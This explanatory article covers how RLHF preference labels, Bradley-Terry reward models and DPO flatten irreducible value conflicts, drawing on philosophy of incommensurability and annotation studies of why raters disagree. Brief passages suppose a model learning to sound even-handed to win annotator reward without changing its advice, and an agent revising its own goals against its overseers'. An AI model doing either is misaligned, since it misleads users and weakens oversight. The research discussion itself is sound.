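# Representing irreducible value conflicts in preference data for language models

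## What a preference comparison records and what it leaves out

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from large amounts of text and then from judgements about their answers. In the second stage, a developer shows a judge, or annotator, a prompt with two answers and asks which answer is better. The annotator may be a paid worker or another language model. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's label make up a preference comparison. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it shapes much of what users notice about a chatbot, including which side it takes on a disputed question.

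Many comparisons have an obvious winner because one answer is right and the other is wrong. Others contain a value conflict, in which each answer serves a value that the other sacrifices. The usual label records a winner in both cases.

Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot whether to move her father into care. He has fallen twice, and he wants to stay at home. Answer A urges the move for his safety, and answer B urges her to respect his wish. Both are accurate, kind and well written. Of ten annotators who compare them, six choose A and four choose B. What a language model learns from those votes depends on how much of the voting data the developer keeps and on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical formula from 1952.

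### Collecting the labels

Current practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by having people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The team stored a preference as full weight on the chosen clip and a tie as half weight on each. They left out every pair that a person said they were unable to compare, so the training data contained no record of those responses.

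*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. On the ranking screen, OpenAI encouraged contractors to mark answers of similar quality as ties. Contractors could also skip a prompt if its task was very unclear.

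The instructions also settled many value conflicts in advance. The contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful but risky answer could therefore win under one set of instructions and lose under the other, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed. When two answers were about equally helpful but harmful or untruthful in different ways, the evaluation instructions told contractors to rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user, and to mark a tie if the task left that unclear. A tie under that rule can mean that the two answers are equally good, or that the contractor could not weigh one kind of harm against another.

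Rating scales also vary in whether they allow a tie. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in some early language-model work, that has no midpoint and so forces annotators to favour one response. Developers usually reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the training data doesn't distinguish an annotator who slightly prefers response A from one who finds response B indefensible.

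Many annotators today are language models, largely because they cost less. Lambert puts a human label at a dollar or more and a model's label at under a cent. He describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and model labels as biased with little noise. On the care question, a model judge with a slight but steady lean towards safety might choose A ten times out of ten, and the data would not show the split among people.

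### From labels to scores

A reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number, a score for an answer to a prompt. Developers fit the scores to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores and d for the gap s(A) − s(B). Then:

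P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give even odds. If A scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the odds, since the formula uses only the gap. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points estimates the chance that one player will beat the other.

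Training looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. In practice it minimises a penalty, −ln P, averaged over the labels. If the developer keeps all ten votes on the care question, the average penalty is

−0.6 · ln P − 0.4 · ln(1 − P)

and it is lowest when P equals 0.6. The gap that produces this probability is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model has then learned the vote share correctly, and the vote share is all it has learned about the disagreement.

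If the developer keeps only the majority label, "A won", the penalty becomes −ln P, with no second term that rises as the gap widens. The penalty is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so only other comparisons or a deliberate limit on training can stop the scores from moving further apart. The record would be the same if all ten annotators had voted for A, or if the dataset had collected one vote per comparison and the annotator happened to be one of the six. With one vote per comparison, the split can survive only in the aggregate, if the dataset holds enough similar questions on which other annotators voted the other way.

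The scores then guide the language model itself. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from the model's starting point; a constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the form of the ideal solution, and from it follows a simple rule for any two answers:

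new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(d/β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the gap is the carefully fitted 0.41. With β at 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the daughter would get A 98% of the time. The last step alone turned a narrow majority into near certainty, since the labelling and the fitting of the scores were both sound. As β shrinks towards zero, the minority answer disappears, which Raheja and Pochhi discuss as "preference collapse".

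A popular shortcut leaves out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO for short, which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It still relies on a preference model such as Bradley-Terry. The trick is to read a score off the language model's own probabilities:

s(A) = β · ln(probability of A now / probability of A at the start)

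Each score also includes a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and this term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a penalty that ordinary training can minimise. For the care question, DPO gives the same result as the longer route, with a target gap of 0.41 and the same odds if all ten votes are kept, and no finite target gap if only the majority label is kept. Lambert notes that standard DPO gives every pair equal weight. A six-to-four split therefore counts as much as a ten-to-nothing one once a developer has reduced both to "chosen" and "rejected".

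### Five causes of a contested comparison

A comparison is contested when annotators split on it or when a single annotator declines to rank the answers, whatever the cause. At least five causes could produce the same six-to-four vote, and the fitted gap would be 0.41 in each case.

Of the possible explanations, carelessness gets the most attention in the standard methods. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the choice. Applied to the care question, that assumption widens the gap from 0.41 to about 0.45, since it attributes part of the minority vote to error. But random answers at that rate are too rare to explain the split. If all ten annotators preferred A and each had a 10% chance of answering at random, four or more would vote for B in about one in a thousand comparisons.

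Annotators who agree about everything else can also disagree when a request is unclear. The daughter may want a recommendation, or she may have already decided and want help telling her father. Annotators who interpret her request differently will judge the answers differently. Unclear requests are common enough to matter. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that annotators marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as "ambiguous".

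The prompt also leaves out whether the father hit his head, whether he understands the risk, and whether the family can pay for help at home. Each annotator guesses at these facts. If they had the doctor's report, they might all choose the same answer.

Suppose everyone reads the request the same way and has the report. Six annotators may firmly believe that a child's first duty is to keep a frail parent safe, while four believe just as firmly that a competent adult decides where he lives. None of the ten finds the question hard. This is disagreement between people, and pairwise votes detect it poorly. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the different types of annotator behind a dataset, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

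The last cause is a conflict within a single judge. She gives weight to both the father's safety and his wish, and neither settles the matter for her. She has to choose one answer, so she picks A. On another day, or with the answers in the other order, she might have picked B. Ten judges like her could easily split six to four, and their record would look the same as that of ten people with firm and opposite convictions who split the same way.

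These causes call for different responses. Better pay or closer checking reduces carelessness, a follow-up question clears up the request, and a fuller prompt supplies the facts. None of these resolves the last two causes, and extra votes would only estimate the 60% more precisely. The usual quality statistic, the rate at which labelers agree, doesn't separate the causes either. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't show why they disagreed on the rest. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert still lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question. The answer depends on the cause, since a slip of the mouse is noise but a judge's inability to rank two answers tells the developer something true about the question.

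### Equally good, or neither better

A judge who declines to choose between two answers may be indifferent, meaning that she finds them equally good. Or she may find them incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the word "incommensurable" for the second case, as many philosophers do, and gives the standard way of telling the two apart, the small improvement test.

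For the care question, the test starts with a slightly improved version of answer A, called A+, which might add a short list of things to check when visiting a care home. The judge agrees that A+ is better than A, and is then asked to compare A+ with B. If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, so she should choose A+. If she still cannot choose, A and B were never equal. Most people would expect her to still be unable to choose, because the checklist does not bear on whether the father's safety outweighs his wish.

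Suppose judges split evenly between A and B, split evenly between A+ and B, and all prefer A+ to A. Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce this pattern. The even splits require A and A+ to have the same score as B, and therefore as each other, but the unanimous preference requires A+ to score far higher than A. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so any model that gives each answer a single score, including versions of Bradley-Terry that allow ties, assumes what decision theorists call completeness: for every pair of options, either one is better or they are equally good.

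The test can rule out equality without showing that the answers are incomparable, because the judge may simply lack information. A judge who suspects that one answer is much better but does not know which will also remain undecided when a checklist is added to one of them. Wang separates choices that are hard because information is missing from choices that would stay hard with every fact known, but grants that a minority of philosophers attribute all such hardness to ignorance. The test is also hard to run on votes. If the checklist adds only 0.1 to a score, the formula predicts that an even split moves to 52.5%, and it would take about 1,600 votes to put that shift two standard errors away from no change, so a continued split among ten annotators shows very little.

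Two options can be comparable even when the values behind them conflict. Wang stresses that incomparability is a relation between options, and that a choice can be easy even when the values at stake differ in kind. If the father had fallen twenty times and left the gas on twice, the move would still take away his independence, but most judges would choose A without hesitation.

### Three states of a trained model

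The trained model may still represent what the label leaves out. A reward model outputs one number, but a small final layer computes it from a long list of internal numbers, which could represent both the father's safety and his wish. The language model that writes the answers has also learned from ordinary text, some of it presumably about ageing parents, before it is trained on any preference labels.

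After training, a model that answers the daughter could be in one of three states. In the first, the model represents the conflict, and this affects its answers. It may weigh the father's safety against his wish, or change its advice when she adds that both falls were minor. In the second, the conflict is represented but suppressed. The model's internal states encode that two values are at stake, but its reply urges the move as though there were no reason against it. "Suppressed" here does not imply any intention to hide the conflict. In the third, the conflict is absent, and the model's internal states do not differ in any relevant way from those for a plain question about safety.

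A suppressed conflict and an absent one can produce identical replies, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal activations. Researchers commonly do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to see what information they carry. A balanced reply is also weak evidence that the model represents the conflict. If annotators tend to reward answers that sound even-handed, a model can learn to add a sentence about respecting his wishes to every such reply while giving the same recommendation whatever the daughter tells it. A better test is to vary the facts, from one fall and a strong wish to ten falls and a mild one, and check whether the advice changes. Even then, a model that weighs safety against the wish on a single scale would pass as easily as one that treats the two answers as incomparable, and distinguishing those two requires something like the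 small improvement test.

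## Philosophical arguments about choices with no correct ranking

The small improvement test can rule out a tie, but it can't rule out that one answer is better and the judge has failed to see it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether some choices have no correct ranking even for someone who knows every fact. A developer who adds a label for such choices assumes that they exist.

### The case for missing rankings

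The standard example comes from Sartre (1946), who described a pupil's dilemma. The young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived for him alone. He could leave for England and join the Free French Forces, or stay and help her to live. Sartre found that none of the usual sources of guidance settled the choice. Christian doctrine required the pupil to love his neighbour, but did not specify whether that meant his mother or his countrymen. Kant's rule against treating people as means counted against both options, since he would be using whichever side he left to fend for itself. He could not rely on his feelings either, because he could prove that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

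Later philosophers simplified the example. In Sartre's version, the pupil also doubted that he would ever reach the fighting, since he might get stuck in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office. Wang instead stipulates that the pupil knows exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, and still finds neither option better. The change matters because the original story mixes ignorance about outcomes with difficulty in weighing them.

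The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such options stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives her example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable to everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

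This argument may prove too much. By the same reasoning, a small difference cannot turn a sculptor who is worse than Mozart into one who is not, so Michelangelo would be worse than Mozart.

Chang uses "incomparable" only for pairs that stand in no positive relation. On the wider definition (neither is better and they are not equal), pairs on a par are incomparable too. Whether a pair is on a par or stands in no positive relation, an annotator would have to record no winner and no tie. The distinction matters when someone has to act, because Chang thinks parity can justify a choice but the absence of any positive relation cannot.

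Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, give an account that is easier to calculate with. They start from the set of permissible preference orderings, which are all the rankings a person could hold without making a mistake. A is better than B if every permissible ordering ranks A higher, and the two are equally good if every ordering ranks them level. If the orderings differ on how A and B compare, typically because there is more than one reasonable way to weigh the criteria, then A and B are incomparable.

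Invented scores can illustrate this for the daughter who asks whether to move her father into care. Answer A urges the move and scores 8 for safety and 2 for independence. Answer B urges respect for his wish to stay and scores 2 and 8. Suppose that any weight on safety between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest going to independence. At 0.4, A totals 4.4 and B totals 5.6. At 0.6 the totals swap, so neither answer wins at every reasonable weight and the two are incomparable. If A's safety score rises to 8.5, A still loses at 0.4 and wins at 0.6, which is the pattern used to identify incomparability in the small improvement test. If the father has fallen twenty times and left the gas on, B's scores might drop to 0 and 4, and then A wins at every weight in the range.

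Hájek and Rabinowicz also treat incomparability as a matter of degree. Einstein and Bach are very hard to rank for genius, Einstein and Schumann are less hard, and Einstein and Salieri are easy. Their simplest measure is the share of permissible orderings that put one item above the other. If nearly all of them rank an item higher, it is "almost better". A six-to-four vote among annotators counts people, so it shouldn't be read as a share of permissible orderings. A hundred annotators might all hold the same ordering while none of them holds another that is just as reasonable.

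Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. Suppose four options can be ordered, from best to worst, as 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 or 1-4-3-2. Two of the three orderings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3, but all three put 1 above 4. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the pairs 1-2, 2-3 and 3-4 would nevertheless give option 4 odds of 8 to 1 over option 1. Hájek and Rabinowicz developed their account of "almost better" to escape a puzzle in population ethics. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) argue in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* that it does so only with serious drawbacks, but the definitions do not depend on that use.

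The account cannot prove that more than one ordering is permissible. Someone who believes 0.5 is the only correct weight on safety will say that answers A and B are exactly equal, and that A+ is better than both.

### The case that a ranking always exists

Philosophers who deny that rankings are ever missing have to explain why people hesitate. Some of them, such as Forrester, attribute the hesitation to ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the options are comparable but that we lack the knowledge to compare them. On this view, Wang's stipulation that Sartre's student knows "every fact" leaves open whether he knows how much each outcome is worth. He may know what will happen to his mother and to the war without knowing this, so he would still lack knowledge he needs to rank them. If "every fact" includes facts about worth, a defender of the ignorance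 view can reply that a student who knew them all would have a ranking. Wang says that he disagrees with this view but chooses not to argue against it.

John Broome and others think that "better" is vague. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs does not remove. If "better" is like this, it may be neither true nor false that the move is better than staying at home. Someone who believes in incomparability says it is false. On the vagueness view, the move is better, worse or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. The small improvement test cannot distinguish these positions, since a slightly improved borderline case is usually still a borderline case. The vagueness view has the advantage of assuming less, because everyone already accepts that some words are vague. Broome also argues, more ambitiously, that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist, but this argument relies on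 a principle about comparatives that has attracted many counterexamples.

Reducing all values to one might also produce a ranking, but does not guarantee it. If only wellbeing mattered, the daughter would need to know which option leaves the family better off, and any remaining doubt would seem to be about the facts. But Chang points to Mill, who thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and a difference in quality could make two amounts of a single value incomparable.

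Feelings are a poor guide to whether two options can be ranked. James Griffin observes that a person who clearly prefers vanilla can still feel that something irreplaceable is lost when she takes two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate. Agony does not show incomparability either. In *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and the two options may be equally bad, which would make them comparable. An annotator's unease, or a chatbot's expression of it, is therefore weak evidence that no correct ranking exists.

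For preference data, the dispute mostly affects how to interpret the scores. If one answer is better but nobody can tell which, a developer can treat a score of 60% for A as confidence that A is better. That interpretation doesn't apply if neither answer is better, because there is then no fact about which is better to be confident of.

### Wang's case against optimisers

Wang assumes that incomparable options exist and asks whether AI agents can detect them. He argues that they cannot, because their designers build them to find the best option. Engineers have two basic ways to handle several objectives at once, and he thinks neither helps.

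The more common method is a weighted sum. The planner in a self-driving car scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight, and takes the path with the best total. Like a reward model's score, the total is a single number, so the method cannot represent incomparable options, and this step of the argument is sound. With a weight of 0.6 on safety, answer A beats answer B by 1.2 points, but the total does not show that a weight of 0.4 was just as reasonable.

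The alternative is to compute a Pareto front, the set of options for which no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another. Wang describes a team that simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, plotted the ones on the front, and left the choice among them to policymakers. A front rules out some options, but it can still include pairs in which one option is obviously better, such as preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. The two care answers after twenty falls can also both be on it, because A is better on safety and B on independence, even though A is better overall at every reasonable weighting.

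Fronts also include options that are exactly equal in value. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or may find the two bundles incomparable, but both bundles are on the front in either case. This step of Wang's argument also holds. A slight improvement to A correctly leaves B on the front, but unfortunately so does an enormous improvement to A's safety.

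Wang concludes from these two steps that no agent designed as an optimiser can identify a hard choice. This is broader than the steps support, since they show only that neither one fixed set of weights nor a comparison without weights is enough. Wang also suggests running several reward models with different weights, each of which is still an optimiser. He grants that the argument may not apply to language models, which predict text and, unlike a car's planner, do not choose between real options. His point about language models is that developers have already settled the trade-offs in training by building a single reward.

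He then describes three problems that the failure causes. The blockage problem arises when the values a system should follow have no exact exchange rate. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree, with complete certainty, that a range of weightings is acceptable and that a particular choice is therefore hard. A system with one weighting cannot reproduce that judgment. The problem does not arise for pure utilitarians or for people who rank their principles in strict order of priority. But "blockage" is a strong word for it, because a system that uses any one of the acceptable weightings will always do something the experts accept. It goes wrong only if it reports that the choice was easy, or if the experts wanted it to stop and ask.

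The untrustworthiness problem starts from the intuition that something would be wrong with Sartre's student if he had made up his mind without difficulty. Wang expects people to be just as suspicious of an AI agent that never finds a choice hard, though he concedes that they have long let ordinary software make choices for them without requiring it to find those choices hard. A developer could easily fix the problem in the wrong way by training a chatbot to say that it finds a choice difficult, which would win trust without changing how the chatbot decides.

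The unreliability problem bears most directly on preference data. If Wang picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, he may prefer Lisbon, he may have picked it arbitrarily, or he may have started undecided and deliberated his way to a preference. The record looks the same in each case. This is clearly true of a single choice, but Wang also holds that choice behaviour alone can never clearly separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. He is right about uncertainty. But his own small improvement test is a pattern of choices, so enough choices among A, A+ and B would distinguish incomparability from equality, though this would take a lot of data.

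An obvious remedy is to give annotators an "incommensurable" button next to the one for a tie. Wang objects that the concept is unfamiliar and that most people could not reliably tell it apart from uncertainty or indifference. Experts could, but a small group of them would not represent the public. He offers no annotation data for his empirical claim about most people. His objection may also assume that annotators need to understand more than the task requires. A person can have incomplete preferences without having a word for them, just as she can follow rules of grammar that she could not state. To show them, she only has to decline to rank two answers, and decline again after a small improvement to one. It is harder to rule out that she is uncertain. A developer can ask her whether more facts would settle the matter, but she could predict wrongly.

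Wang also criticises *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors. According to Wang, the paper makes a similar point about preference data but treats incomparability as "bounded rationality", an economists' term that suggests a flaw in the chooser or a lack of information. Wang replies that neither applies to Sartre's student. If gaps in people's preferences come from their limitations, a developer has some reason to fill them with a better judge's ranking, but if the gaps come from the values themselves, any such ranking is the developer's own addition. The student's case cannot settle which explanation is right, because anyone who favours bounded rationality can say that the student, too, would rank the options if he could think for longer.

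Wang reports that Zhi-Xuan and co-authors' remedy is for AI systems to follow norms suited to their role instead of preferences. He objects that those norms can also produce incomparable options, and that relying on experts makes the approach less democratic. The second objection also applies to his own suggestion, since somebody has to decide which weightings are acceptable.

### What a conflict label means

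Whether Wang's objections to the extra button succeed depends on why a developer consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the evidence role, they supply information about facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide the matter as a representative sample of the public.

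Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classifies an early Anthropic project as evidence because Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. He does not discuss conflict labels, but under his distinction the same label on the care question could have four different meanings.

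| Annotator's role | Meaning of a conflict label | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer would not rank these answers either | Compare it with the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | The values at stake leave the answers unranked | Look for agreement among qualified judges |
| Evidence about a community | People in this community are divided or torn | Survey a representative sample |
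| Authority | The public's representatives decline to pick a side | Check that the selection of annotators was fair |

Wang worries that people will confuse incomparability with doubt, but this is mainly a problem when their answers are treated as evidence about a fact. Under extension, a developer can use worked examples to teach annotators how to use the button. Under authority, annotators are making a decision, so they don't need to have discovered anything. Wang also worries that experts represent nobody, which is an objection to authority but hardly applies to extension.

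Coyne says that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, extension or authority can be appropriate but evidence is not. That is right for labels that name a winner, since nobody can give evidence for a winner that does not exist. It is less convincing for conflict labels, because if some options are incomparable, that is a fact about them, and a careful annotator's judgement is evidence of it.

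The role also determines whether agreement between annotators is a sign of quality. Coyne thinks it can be under extension or when the evidence concerns a fact, but not when annotators represent a divided public. Developers seldom tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI asked its contractors to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves a contractor unsure whether to apply company policy, her own view or the community's. If a conflict button were added to those instructions, its data would mix all four meanings together.

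Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities and treating each quality's labels as extension, evidence or authority, whichever suits it. He admits that this doesn't settle how to weigh the qualities against each other, and says that the same choice among the three roles arises for the weighing. Most of what has to be decided in the care question is how to weigh the qualities.

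### Keeping disagreement when a system has to act

Some researchers think developers should preserve disagreement whether or not it improves a model. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) describe how language processing researchers used to treat variation between annotators as noise to remove, and later saw it as a signal that could improve performance. They want researchers to treat legitimate variation as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values.

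This last step matters in practice because a developer who values disagreement only as a signal has no reason to keep it once majority labels produce a model that scores better. But much of Xu and colleagues' argument for this step concerns consequences. They note that chatbots can shape users' decisions and political beliefs, and that safety tests need to consider social context. These are good reasons to keep the data, but they do not show that variation is valuable for its own sake, which remains closer to an assumption than a conclusion.

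Their proposal also does not capture a single annotator who is torn, because it concerns differences between people. Xu and colleagues discuss ties separately and propose one "tie" label, which they connect with both options of roughly equal value and incomparable options. This label merges the two cases that the small improvement test is meant to distinguish.

A practical objection to these arguments is that a system must often act. A self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice to its driver, and someone must receive a donated liver. Xu and colleagues accept this point and compare the situation to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and records the dissents. The need to act is a reason to adopt a rule for choosing, but not to delete the minority's votes from the training data.

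Philosophers disagree about when a choice between incomparable options is justified. On a strict standard, an option must be at least as good as every alternative, so no choice between incomparable options is justified. The economist Amartya Sen defends a weaker standard, on which an option only has to be no worse than the others, so choosing either one is justified. Chang thinks that a machine facing a hard choice should halt and wait for a human. Wang objects that waiting defeats the purpose of automating fast decisions. He says a system could instead pick at random, or rethink its priorities until it has a preference, as people sometimes do. He knows of no technology that lets an AI agent rethink its priorities as autonomously as people do, and he is unsure whether anyone should want it, since an agent that revises its own goals might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

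A chatbot, unlike a car, can set out both considerations and leave the decision to the daughter. An agent told to arrange the father's care has to act, and letting it pick either option can cause problems when it chooses repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who chooses a career in music over one in law, later swaps it for a slightly worse career in law, and then swaps that for a slightly worse career in music. Sen's standard allows every swap because each is between incomparable options, yet she ends up worse off than she began. Similarly, an agent that made each choice afresh could move the father into a care home and then back to his own house with less help than he had before. Broome argues that a person should stick to her earlier choice unless she is prepared to repudiate it. An agent could follow that advice only if it kept a record of what it had chosen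 and turned down.

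## Annotation studies of why people disagree about model answers

Philosophers can argue that some pairs of answers have no correct ranking, but their arguments don't show how often such pairs appear in training data. Several teams have studied datasets in which many people labelled the same items. They mostly infer why people disagreed from the wording of the answers or the pattern of the ratings, so the share of disagreement that comes from value conflict has to be estimated indirectly.

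### Ten causes of split votes

The most detailed study, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses two existing datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair, chose a winner or a tie, and marked the winner as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They also restored the samples with high disagreement that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

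*Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?* counts a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every annotator marked a tie or only a slight preference. By this standard, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotator agreement was 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

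To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement with each other on the causes was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on the same kind of scale. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
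|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | When and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
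| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether a claimed inability justifies holding back | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | Whether an error is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

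Most disagreement comes from style and unclear tasks. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements reflect annotators' individual preferences and far fewer reflect annotator error, which contradicts the usual practice of treating a dissenting vote as noise.

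Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 has a category for value conflict. The closest match is disagreement about safety, where one answer typically does more of what the user asked and the other does more to prevent harm. Safety disagreements account for 16% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, or about 6% of all its pairs. HelpSteer2's sample had none, though counting disputes over whether to comply or refuse instead gives about 1% of all pairs. The difference is probably due to the prompts, since some of the prompts in MultiPref come from a set that Anthropic built to study harmlessness. A developer who collects more prompts of that kind will find more value conflict.

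A broader definition of value conflict gives a much higher estimate. The long necklace answer is more thorough, but the short one is quicker to read. If that trade-off counts as a value conflict, most diverging pairs contain one. But a chatbot can resolve a dispute over length by giving the short answer and offering to say more, while nothing similar would settle the care question.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers read each pair. If the answer urging the move were twice as long as the other, a coder might attribute disagreement on the care question to verbosity, even if every annotator was thinking about the father.

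### Reward models and model judges on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models reflect these disagreements. They trained models on each dataset, starting from the open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 pairs kept out of training. Some models learned from one aggregated label per pair, and others from every annotator's label.

These models couldn't predict from the text alone that people would disagree about a new pair of answers. Training on every label should help in theory, because the model then learns to give two answers similar scores when the vote is divided, but this applies only to pairs it has trained on.

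The test treated a small gap between two answers' scores as a sign that annotators were divided. It measured how often a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 on MultiPref with aggregated labels and 0.438 with all labels. On HelpSteer2 they scored 0.482 and 0.489. Two much larger reward models built by other teams also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.494 and 0.400. Results below 0.5 mean that the gaps tended to be slightly wider for divided pairs than for pairs on which annotators agreed.

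Another kind of reward model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores directly, has the same problem. With aggregated labels, its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner and 1.34 points when they had significant preferences in both directions. Training a language model on those scores would push it towards one answer almost as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree.

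Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for each answer instead of a single score. The model treats an annotator's opinion of the answer as a draw from a normal distribution with those values. If the draws for A and B differ by less than 0.5, the predicted label is a tie. If they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, it is a slight preference, and if they differ by more, a significant one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of each label match the annotators' labels. It also accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers similarly.

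Suppose A's mean is 0.3 above B's and that last adjustment is not applied. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will significantly prefer either answer. If both are instead 1.5, it predicts that 29% will significantly prefer A and 20% B. A single score per answer would give the same gap of 0.3 in both cases, so it would not distinguish general indifference from a sharp split.

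Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means, and flag a pair as divided if the result is low. The method scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted which answer annotators preferred about as well as the ordinary models did. A variant that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 did better on HelpSteer2, at 0.648. This is better than guessing, but it still ranks pairs in the wrong order about 35% of the time. Because most of the splits in the training data concern style or unclear tasks, a high predicted spread is also weak evidence that values are in conflict.

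Language models that act as judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. Using a standard judging prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and in 73.8% of those on which they diverged. It named one in only 42.6% of the pairs that most people had called a tie, so it could withhold a verdict, but it did so about as often when people diverged as when they agreed. When people disagreed over complying or refusing, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

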